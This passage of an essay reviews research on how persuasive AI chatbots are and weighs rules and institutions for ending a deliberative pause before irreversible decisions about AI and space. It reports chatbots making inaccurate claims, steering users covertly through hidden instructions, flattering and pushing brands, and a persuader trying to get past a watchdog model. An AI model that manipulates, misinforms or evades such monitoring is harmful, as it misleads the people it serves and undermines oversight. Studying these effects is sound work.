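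Giving the models personal information about the participant made them less than half a point more persuasive, although many people had feared that AI would persuade by tailoring its arguments to each listener. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore have built a chatbot as persuasive as a leading company's product.

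Facts worked better than stories or moral appeals. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. But the facts were often wrong. Fact-checkers and a checking model rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, that share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it was told to supply information. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

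The errors don't seem to have persuaded people, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Perhaps a model that must produce many claims runs out of good ones. Either way, the result undermines Milgrom and Roberts's assumption that rival persuaders can't fake facts.

### Conversations with voters

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had several thousand voters talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The experiments took place before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Video advertisements typically have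 smaller effects. About a third of the change remained more than a month later, close to the 36–42% that Hackenburg's team found after one month.

The models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though every model had instructions to be truthful. Two campaigns that use the same AI might therefore not be equally reliable. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect on voters in an ordinary campaign could differ (Nature Asia, 2025).

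### AI against expert persuaders

If AI only matched a good human speaker, a deliberation with AI would be much like one with lobbyists. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Their human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, each a semifinalist or better at a leading international tournament, and four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. These are the average shifts, compared with people who had chatted about something neutral:

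| Persuader | Shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. The tool may have helped them a little, though the gain could be due to chance.

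The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With the limits on length and speed, it also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Listeners were poor at noticing errors. Whether they felt a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

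The researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI had also persuaded people to give about 15p more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional fundraisers had. When the same people received another bonus four and a half months later, neither the AI's effect nor the fundraisers' effect was detectable.

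### Persuasion over eight weeks

In all these experiments, people were paid to have a conversation about politics. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided them into groups. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

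Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions are spread), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimated that the open conversation would have changed a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Their estimate for covert persuasion was one point, which could easily be due to chance.

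The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income and did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. 40% of the group never encountered the subject, although the researchers added features halfway through to encourage talk about economics. People who did receive an argument shifted their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark persuades much less than a long discussion. Users also found this chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

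These results are reassuring about everyday use but less so about deliberation, because delegates to a convention on space would be there to discuss space. An earlier test is a better comparison. Velez and colleagues paid 2,922 of the same participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to present social media either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

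There is less evidence on persuasion that changes what people value. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that participants' moral judgements were still shifted about two weeks after the conversation. Only 47 people, most of them young adults, took part in the follow-up, so the result needs repeating with a much larger group.

### Warnings and watchdogs

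People can partly resist AI persuasion if they know to expect it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 American participants a short warning before a political conversation with an AI. They warned that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in opinion by about 48% (uncertainty range 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the AI would take gave no clear extra protection.

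*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result across 60 policy issues. A notice that disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade and its methods reduced the shift by 6.8 points, compared with an otherwise identical notice without that disclosure.

But people can become harder to persuade without judging any better. Someone who discounts every argument by half is less likely to be misled by bad arguments but also learns less from good ones. Orchinik and Rand chose political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, so they could not tell whether the warning made people's views more accurate. They found that the warning had no significant effect on people's general trust in AI.

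A person could also have a second AI watch the first. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that flattered them, pushed particular brands or otherwise tried to steer them. Some participants saw an animated dog that warned them whenever a separate model detected manipulation. They followed 54% of the steered recommendations, compared with 72% for people without warnings. Three other versions had no clear effect, including one that made people write a response to each warning. Across all groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves.

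This is close to what Alice would need to listen safely to Bob in Christiano's example. But each group had only about 30 people, the decisions were minor, and nobody had instructed the chatbot to get past the watchdog, whereas Bob's AI would try to.

### One advocate or two

The theory of rival persuaders suggests that two opposed advisers should inform people much better than one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using questions with a correct answer about scientific and technical developments that few people know about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

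The share who were right rose from 41% to 58%. When a single copy argued for one of the two answers and participants could question it, the share went from 51% to 49%, so one advocate did not help. This fits the theory, although the groups were small (about 80 or 90 people each, judging by the percentages). By design, about half of the participants also started with a mistaken view of the general subject, which left more errors to correct. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 46% to 65%.

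AI judges gained less. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but most of the other models showed no comparable gain and some did worse. Carro and colleagues also found that when a panel's members were alike, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

A chatbot that presents both sides can also change fewer minds than one that always disagrees with the user. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) tested three chatbots on 83 participants. The one that always disagreed changed the opinions of 59% of its users, compared with 31% for a balanced one and 33% for one that always agreed. Someone who judged a deliberation by how many people changed their minds would therefore prefer the chatbot that always disagreed to the balanced one.

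### What people conclude in Deliberative Polls

Political questions have no answer key, so researchers need some other standard for good influence. One candidate is the Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the 1980s. It has five steps:

1. Organisers choose a random, representative sample of citizens and ask for their opinions.
2. The participants read balanced briefing materials that experts have checked.
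3. They discuss the issues in small groups.
4. They put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
5. They answer the original questions again.

Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford has run more than 150 of these polls. Participants usually learn a good deal, and their average opinion often changes substantially. America in One Room brought 523 voters together in 2019. Among them, the share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from about two-thirds to about one-third, and Democrats' support for a costly plan to give every newborn a government bond fell from about 60% to about 20%. Discussion tends to bring the parties closer on complicated policies, but less so on issues that are mainly about people's identity.

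There is less evidence on whether these opinions last. About a year after America in One Room, participants still differed from a control group in how they voted. The researchers attributed this to greater political engagement, which can persist even if people return to their old views on particular policies. A Deliberative Poll also combines reading, discussion and expert advice, so its results alone don't show which of these changed people's minds.

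### DeliberationBench

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether AI moves people's opinions in the same direction as a Deliberative Poll does. The researchers had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with one of six leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. A control group talked to the same models about travel. The researchers compared the average opinion change on each proposal with the change in one of four earlier Deliberative Polls, which covered climate policy, elections, taxes and benefits, and the design of chatbots.

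Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after conversations with AI, and the control group showed no such pattern. The six models had similar effects, although users rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

One notable difference was that the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the Deliberative Polls, but not after conversations with AI. Hewitt and colleagues suggested that users may be more likely to hear what they want to hear from the models than from a stranger in the other party, but they did not test this explanation.

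Deliberative Polls are an attractive standard. People who disagree about taxes are unlikely to agree on which way an AI should move public opinion, but they might agree that balanced information and discussion with opponents are a fair way to change someone's mind. The process also gives people reasons they can examine, so it seems to respect their judgement.

Agreement with the polls doesn't show that the opinions are correct or that the AI changed them by fair means, since a model could reach the same result through flattery. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledged that organisers must choose what goes into the briefing materials, and that the ideal behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy. Someone who accepts Mouffe's view that no procedure is neutral would say that the benchmark measures how closely an AI's influence resembles one particular kind. Polls also go out of date, and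 an AI that gave people better information than a poll's organisers had could score worse.

A more serious limitation bears on the persuasion objection. The benchmark tests for a pattern across many proposals, so a model could match the polls on 64 of them and mislead people about the one its owner cared about without changing the overall result much. Hewitt and colleagues recommended examining large differences individually, especially where a difference would benefit the company that built the model.

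### The Habermas Machine

Earlier researchers had used AI to run a deliberation rather than take part in one. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system presented the statement that would win a vote based on those predicted rankings. The members criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

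In experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. The mediators were fellow participants, not professionals. The groups were less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions.

The system was designed to maximise the group's approval, and a group can approve of something false. Several statements might also win approval, and whoever controls the mediator could then choose the one that suited them, though nobody in these experiments tried to do that.

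Since then, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* has noted that researchers have done little to test how well such systems work. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. Participants in a Deliberative Poll meet their opponents face to face, while the Habermas Machine passes edited statements between its participants. Mediating this way could make agreement easier to reach but less likely to survive the next disagreement, though the published experiments aren't enough to tell.

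### From a short chat to a long deliberation

In one respect, these results favour a civilisation deliberating for years before it launches its probes. A single conversation has most of its effect straight away, and about 85% of the AI's effect had gone when Hackenburg's team returned to its participants five to ten months later. A vote held that long after the last campaign would reflect much less of it. But people may forget good arguments just as quickly, so the delegates would need some way to keep reviewing the evidence.

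A persuader could also return repeatedly during a long deliberation. Suppose it talks to a delegate every month, each conversation moves the delegate by 12.9 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives to the next month. The shift would level off at 21.5 points just after each conversation and 8.6 just before the next. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations add up like this. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset of conversations in which people discussed one topic with the same model over four weeks, and these data may help researchers find out.

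The rules of a deliberation could remove some of AI's advantages. Limits on length and speed reduced AI's persuasiveness to the level of expert debaters, and a slower debate would also give people more time to check claims. But expert debaters are still persuasive, and such limits would be hard to enforce on AI advisers talking privately to delegates.

The accuracy figures are less encouraging. The civilisation in the worked example needed deliberation to be right more than 70% of the time. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised individuals' accuracy to 58% and weighted voting raised groups' accuracy to 65%. The participants were members of the public who had read a few hundred words about an unfamiliar subject, so a careful process lasting years could do much better.

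Having more people decide might also help. If each of 101 judges has a 58% chance of being right and they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 95% of the time. But judges who read the same debate tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 80% of them get the answer right on 60% of the questions, and only 24% do on the rest. The average judge is still right 58% of the time, but the majority of a large panel is right on only 60% of the questions. A larger panel therefore doesn't protect against a persuader who can mislead most people about a particular question.

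These experiments are weakest as evidence about the real case where values are concerned. Carro and colleagues used factual questions, so they could check their judges' answers. Nobody could check a verdict between the total view and a critical-level view of population ethics that way, so even a perfect experiment on factual debates would leave that part of p unknown.

The experiments are also limited by their low stakes. Delegates deciding the future of other galaxies would presumably take more care than participants earning £12 an hour, but persuaders would also spend far more to win. The AI could also be far more capable, though Hackenburg and colleagues noted in 2025 that there may be psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded. If so, a superintelligence might not be much more persuasive than present models. Experiments with present models can't establish where those limits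 are.

Researchers could test conditions closer to the real case before superintelligence exists. Groups could deliberate for several months, with their own AI advisers, about questions whose answers will become known later. Opposing teams would try to influence the result, one using a much better model than the other. If the groups still became more accurate, that would be much stronger evidence than an experiment with ten-minute chats can provide.

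## When to stop deliberating, and who decides

Even a deliberation that works has to end. The worked example left out the choice of when to stop, because the civilisation waited once, received a verdict and followed it. Suppose instead that it can stop at the end of any month.

### A month-by-month example

As before, launching is worth +100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4, so acting at once is worth 20. Each month of waiting costs 3. If the civilisation stops after t months, and its verdict is then right with probability p, waiting is worth

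60p − 40(1 − p) − 3t = 100p − 40 − 3t

Suppose it learns quickly at first and then more slowly:

| Months of deliberation | Accuracy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 28 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 29 |

The best time to stop is after the third month, because another month is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by more than three percentage points, and the fourth would raise it by only two.

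Stopping a month late loses very little here, but the loss becomes large if deliberation never ends. If accuracy stays at 0.81, waiting is worth 20 after seven months, no better than launching without deliberation. After fourteen months it is worth −1, worse than never launching.

Now suppose a persuasion campaign cuts accuracy to 0.70 in the third month. Following the verdict at the end of that month is worth 21, whereas stopping after the second month would have been worth 28. If the civilisation notices the damage, it can go back to the second month's verdict, which is now worth 25. Continuing to deliberate is better than going back only if accuracy recovers to more than 0.77 by the end of the fourth month.

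The hard part is noticing that p has fallen, because delegates can't observe it and an effective campaign may leave them more confident than before. Organisers could mix in test questions to which they already know the answers, but even with 1,000 new questions every month, a fall from 74% to 70% would stand out from chance only about half the time. Organisers also can't use test questions to tell whether the delegates' judgements about values are getting better or worse.

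Judging by the last month's progress can also lead a civilisation to stop deliberating too early. If accuracy were 0.66 after one month, 0.67 after two and 0.80 after three, stopping at those points would be worth 23, 21 and 31. A civilisation that stopped as soon as another month lowered this value would stop after the second month and miss the third month's gain.

### Four rules for ending a delay

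Since nobody can read the best stopping time off a table, people have to agree on a rule in advance. Each of the common ones can go wrong in several ways:

| Rule | Ends too early if | Lasts too long if | Who could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | the evidence comes late | the work finishes early | anyone able to stall until the date |
| Renewal by vote | voters get tired of waiting | renewal becomes routine | whoever controls the vote or the campaign |
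| Standard of evidence or consent | the judge is lenient | nothing could meet the standard | whoever appoints the judge |
| Unanimous agreement to end | everyone shares the same mistake | one party refuses | any holdout, or whoever pays one |

A fixed end date is the easiest rule to check, but people often extend it. In November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops commercially, which parliament later extended. In 2012, a national research programme reported finding no particular risk to health or the environment, but parliament extended the ban again. Many Swiss farmers and shoppers like the ban, so this may be what voters want, but people who had supported a delay to allow time for research saw it continue after the research was done.

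The effect of a renewal requirement depends on who decides whether to renew. The United States has had a national emergency over Iran since November 1979. By law it lapses each year unless the president renews it, and every president since has done so. The emergency gives the president extra powers over Iranian assets, which the president would lose by letting it lapse.

Giving the vote to the public avoids that conflict of interest but makes persuasion more important. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), David Altman describes how political groups already use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. Frequent votes also favour whoever wants the irreversible step, because they only have to win once. If a campaign for launching has a 10% chance of winning each monthly vote, it has a 72% chance of winning at least one within a year. Requiring it to win a second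 vote several months later, before any launch, would make success much harder, especially if the campaign's effect had faded by then.

Requiring unanimity to end a delay would give every party the veto that worried Hanson. In the Polish parliament of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Neighbouring powers found it cheap to bribe one. Requiring unanimity to continue a delay would instead let any one government end it for everybody.

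### The Statement on Superintelligence

A standard ties the end of a delay to what people have learned or agreed to, as supporters of deliberation want. The best-known example, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, and the institute's newsletter reported more than 15,000 signatures on the day of its release.

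A signatory stressed in Asia Times that the new statement, unlike the same institute's 2023 open letter, was not a call for a temporary pause. The letter had asked developers to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months, and no leading developer did. The new statement sets no end date. It combines a safety pause, which would end with scientific consensus on safety, and a decision pause, which would end with public buy-in.

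The statement does not specify who would certify that its conditions had been met. The United Nations set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its job is to summarise research, not to license technology. Any panel would have to decide whether to count experts employed by AI companies. Including them would give the companies a say in their own case, but excluding them would leave out many of the people who know the systems best. If "broad" agreement means nine experts in ten, slightly more than a tenth of them could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

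A deeper problem is that scientists would have to agree about a system that the ban prevents anyone from building. They could study weaker systems and work on theory, but they might be able to learn some of what they need to know only from experiments the ban forbids. If the standard were applied strictly, the ban could then last forever, although nobody had intended that.

Polls can gauge public buy-in, but their results depend heavily on the question. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently. In September, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half the voters in one poll said AI was moving too fast. A reader's comment under *Statement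 on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) cites another poll, in which only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. None of the respondents were consenting to a particular system under particular safeguards. *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) points out that polls give only a broad indication of how the public might judge different proposals.

A certifier who wanted a favourable answer could choose the question to get one, or hold the poll just after a campaign. Publishing the wording years ahead would help, as would requiring the same result in two polls at least six months apart, because much of the effect of a conversation with AI fades in that time. The certifier would also have to say which public counts, since Americans cannot consent on behalf of everyone else.

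South Africa shows that certification can work. In 1993 the parties negotiating the end of apartheid agreed on an interim constitution and on 34 principles that the final one had to satisfy. They also agreed that a new Constitutional Court would check whether it did. The court rejected the elected assembly's text in September 1996 and approved an amended version that December. The judges could compare a finished document with written criteria, whereas a certifier of superintelligence would first have to decide what "broad" and "strong" mean.

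### A month at a time

In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill proposes letting people decide the length of the delay as they go. The country leading in AI pauses frontier development for one month. If its leaders then see that they need longer, they add another month, and perhaps several more after that. He thinks a leading country could plausibly do this alone without losing its lead, and that this approach is far easier to start than a pause of decades. Leaders can also base each extension on the latest evidence and on better AI advice than anyone has today.

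MacAskill suggests the same approach for the global constitutional convention. If a month is too short to settle who owns space and what rights AIs have, the delegates can adopt a temporary constitution for one year and then renegotiate it. The process could take thousands of years if people insist on doing all the reflection themselves, or only months if they are willing to rely on AI. He expects the depth of reflection to grow in the same way as its length, because leaders who reflect a little may realise how much more they should do.

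In the monthly example, this means asking at the end of each month whether the next one is worth 3. This question is sensible as long as people look more than one month ahead and don't give up when progress is uneven.

A month is very little time to write a constitution. The Philadelphia Convention of 1787 took almost four months, with delegates from only twelve states, who spoke the same language and already shared a government. A convention of every country would probably produce only a temporary constitution, so its terms matter more than the plan for a final one.

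### Could the first month entrench its organisers?

MacAskill offers bootstrapping as the good counterpart of lock-in escape velocity. In both, people use one period to secure the next. He says the convention could succeed "if well-designed", but doesn't set out a design that would keep bootstrapping from turning into lock-in escape velocity.

The organisers might be able to prolong the arrangement without doing anything that looks like a coup. If each monthly renewal has a 90% chance of passing, the arrangement lasts ten months on average. If the organisers can raise that chance to 99%, the average rises to 100 months, or more than eight years. They might do this by choosing the agenda, briefing the delegates or supplying the delegates' AI advisers. The country that convened the meeting would probably have the best AI.

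The convention could also change its own limits. The delegates in Philadelphia had instructions to revise the Articles of Confederation, and any amendment required the approval of all thirteen states. They instead wrote a new constitution that would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had approved it.

It also matters what happens if the year ends without an agreement. If the temporary constitution stays in force, anyone it favours can gain by stalling. It could also last far longer than intended. West Germany's founders adopted the Basic Law in 1949 as a provisional text until the country reunited, and it is still Germany's constitution, though that turned out well. If the temporary constitution lapses instead, the strongest country gains, because it can then do as it likes.

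South Africa's interim constitution handled this better by giving the assembly two years to pass a final text. If the assembly deadlocked, the dispute could go to a referendum. If that failed, the country would hold new elections, so politicians who stalled risked losing their seats.

MacAskill describes bootstrapping as a process that one country starts and invites the rest to join. This probably could entrench whoever ran the first month. The danger would be much smaller if the ban on launching probes and the people running it had different rules. The organisers' powers could expire automatically at the end of each term, with new organisers taking over, while the ban stayed in place until a separate body lifted it. Keeping the ban would then not require keeping the organisers in office.

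Deliberation may also not need a single end point. *Viatopia and Buy-In* (Arel, 2025) describes "ongoing reflection", Owen Cotton-Barratt's idea that people deliberate carefully before each major step instead of trying to work out the whole future first. They could settle the rules for asteroid mining next year and leave decisions about other galaxies for much later. If one group captured the decision about asteroids, it would do less damage than if it captured a single decision about the whole future, though people would have to watch for small steps that together become irreversible.

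### A global citizens' assembly

If neither the organisers nor the companies should decide when to stop, one alternative is a citizens' assembly. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposed that such an assembly set the pace of frontier AI. They see the race between companies, and the larger race between the United States and China, as stag hunts, games in which cooperation depends on trust.

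Landemore and Tang argue that trust of this kind needs verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the sort of access their own employees have, which would help with verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival company has little reason to feel reassured, and a rival government has even less. They want the assembly to represent humanity's diversity and to be independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments.

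Landemore had set out a wider plan for public deliberation a month earlier. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes a global constitution for AI, which people would write in three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. A draft could be ready within months.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
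3. Countries hold their own citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly then ratifies, changes or replaces the draft.

The later stages are a check on the earlier ones, since slower human discussion can overrule the quick draft. Landemore would also report results by region rather than as a single world average, and would have several AI models argue over the text so that there is a record of their disagreements. The United Nations would convene the final assembly, partly to keep the companies from controlling a process they had started. She compares the constitution's force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and preferential chip supplies.

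Citizens' assemblies usually choose their members by lottery and then balance the group to match the population. Tang describes how Taiwan's government texted 200,000 random phone numbers in 2024 to ask what to do about fraudulent online advertisements, and chose 447 people to deliberate. They met online in groups of about ten, and an AI system summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members to speak. Tang says the one rule was that each group had to find something everyone could live with. 85% agreed with the combined package, and the other 15% said they could live with it. Legislation followed, and Tang reports that advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year.

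This rule is a useful compromise between majority voting and unanimity, because a member who dislikes a proposal doesn't have to block it. But Tang notes that the most drastic proposals never get past the group stage. That is good for a law on advertising, but less clearly good for a decision about whether to launch, where one of the two options is drastic by nature.

### Objections to the assembly

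According to DeSmog's *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80* (2026), a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly of 105 people has begun to meet. It is starting with climate and food and plans to take up AI later in the year. If seats followed population, each member would represent 79 million people, so China would have about 18 members, the United States about four, and most countries none. American leaders might not accept such a group as a witness, and members from authoritarian countries might be afraid to disagree with their governments.

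When opinion is closely divided, chance in the lottery could also determine the outcome. If 55% of humanity wanted to continue a delay, a random group of 105 people would have about a 15% chance of containing a majority against it. With 1,000 members, the chance would be about one in a thousand. Balancing the group by age, region and education reduces this risk somewhat, and requiring a two-thirds vote to end the delay would nearly eliminate it in this case.

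An assembly may also be the wrong body for much of the work. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates tasks that suit an assembly, such as judging how much risk is acceptable, from tasks that don't. Xiyue thinks that finding the technical cause of an AI incident takes specialised knowledge, and that sharing the details with a large group could create new dangers. Assemblies are also a poor fit for emergencies, which often need a quick response. This suggests that citizens could decide, for example, that a 1% chance of catastrophe is too high, and experts could then estimate whether a system poses that much risk. The experts would still have a lot of influence, because citizens can't check their estimates.

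Whoever prepares the members has influence too. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes an American council of 100 representative citizens who would choose among constitutions for AI. They would serve for two years after a three-month briefing compiled by experts from government and industry. Three months of one-sided material could affect the outcome more than any later lobbying. Landemore sees a similar problem with AI. She cites a comparison by The Economist of 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed.

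The first assembly might also come too soon. *World citizen assembly about AI* describes a hypothetical climate assembly in the early 1970s that declared air pollution urgent and climate change a long-term problem. Governments might have cited its verdict for decades. An assembly on AI could avoid this by giving its conclusions an expiry date.

The assembly might also change nothing. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) reviewed the first global assembly, which was on climate, and concluded that institutions will not carry out citizens' proposals without outside pressure. A declaration that gains influence over decades is poorly suited to a pause that leaders must renew every month. In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, regardless of what polls showed.

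Some critics think the approach misunderstands politics. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* finds polite discussion among a representative sample "too anodyne", and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* argues that researchers should pay more attention to lasting publics than to small groups that meet for a limited time. A hundred strangers may reach an agreement that unions, churches and parties then refuse to accept because their members took no part in the discussion. This objection is serious if an assembly has the final word, but weaker if the assembly serves as a witness, which mainly has to be hard to bribe and easy for rivals to believe. Members chosen by lottery for a single short term meet both requirements fairly well if they have their own sources of information.

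### AI tools for checking claims

Better tools could give them some. Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut (2026), in *Some tools for collective epistemics*, introduced a set of designs from Forethought for AI systems that help groups work out what is true:

- *Community notes for everything* would attach context to misleading content anywhere on the internet.
- *Rhetoric highlighting* would mark language that persuades without giving good reasons.
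- *Reliability tracking* would record how often a person's or organisation's past claims had held up.
- *Epistemic virtue evaluations* would test AI systems for habits such as honesty and admitting uncertainty.
- *Provenance tracing* would show where a claim originally came from.

The designs are meant to encourage honesty. If people can easily see who has misled them before, a campaigner who lies will lose influence later. The researchers describe the designs as early sketches and expect the technologies that work best to look quite different in some cases.

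Rhetoric highlighting might not help much in a deliberation, since the chatbots in the persuasion experiments relied mainly on factual claims. It could miss a false statistic in a calmly worded sentence. Provenance tracing would catch more, because a delegate could see that 400 messages all relied on the same paid report. It would also make flooding a debate less effective, a tactic that the models of rival persuaders had left out.

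Tracking advisers' reliability can fail for irreversible decisions, where it matters most. A company could keep a perfect record for years and then mislead people just once, about an irreversible launch, because it wouldn't need its reputation afterwards. Tracking works better when advisers expect to be involved in many more decisions, which is another reason to take a series of small steps.

The people running the tools could also become the most powerful persuaders, because they would decide which claims get a warning. The social network X reduces this problem by showing a community note only when users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. That makes a partisan note less likely, but an assumption that everyone shares would never get a note. Delegates could use several tools from competing providers and look closely at the claims on which they differ.

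### Signs that a deliberation is failing

An outside observer can't see whether a verdict about values is right, but can see a good deal of how people are reaching it. These would be reasons to worry:

- Organisers extend the delay without naming anything they expect to learn, or raise the standard once somebody is close to meeting it.
- The people who vote for extensions gain money or office from them, and their powers grow from one term to the next.
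- Delegates become more confident while their answers to test questions get no better.
- Opinion moves when a campaign starts spending and drifts back when the money runs out.
- Members can't state their opponents' case in a form those opponents would accept.
- Critics resign, lose their seats or start publishing anonymously.
- Companies sign contracts or build probes that make sense only if the launch goes ahead, so that the choice is partly made before the vote.

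Stable opinions and continuing disagreement are weak evidence that deliberation is going badly. If hardly anyone changes their mind, the group may have started with a well-informed view. Continuing disagreement may only show that members have different values and are free to say so. Quick agreement on a question that has divided people for centuries would be more suspicious.

The most direct test for capture is to hold the same deliberation several times. Organisers could set up a dozen assemblies, keep them apart, and randomly assign each one an AI adviser from one of several companies. Some disagreement would be normal, because two assemblies that are each right 79% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, would reach different verdicts about a third of the time. But if most assemblies with one company's adviser vote to launch and most with another's vote to wait, the choice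 of adviser is determining the outcome.
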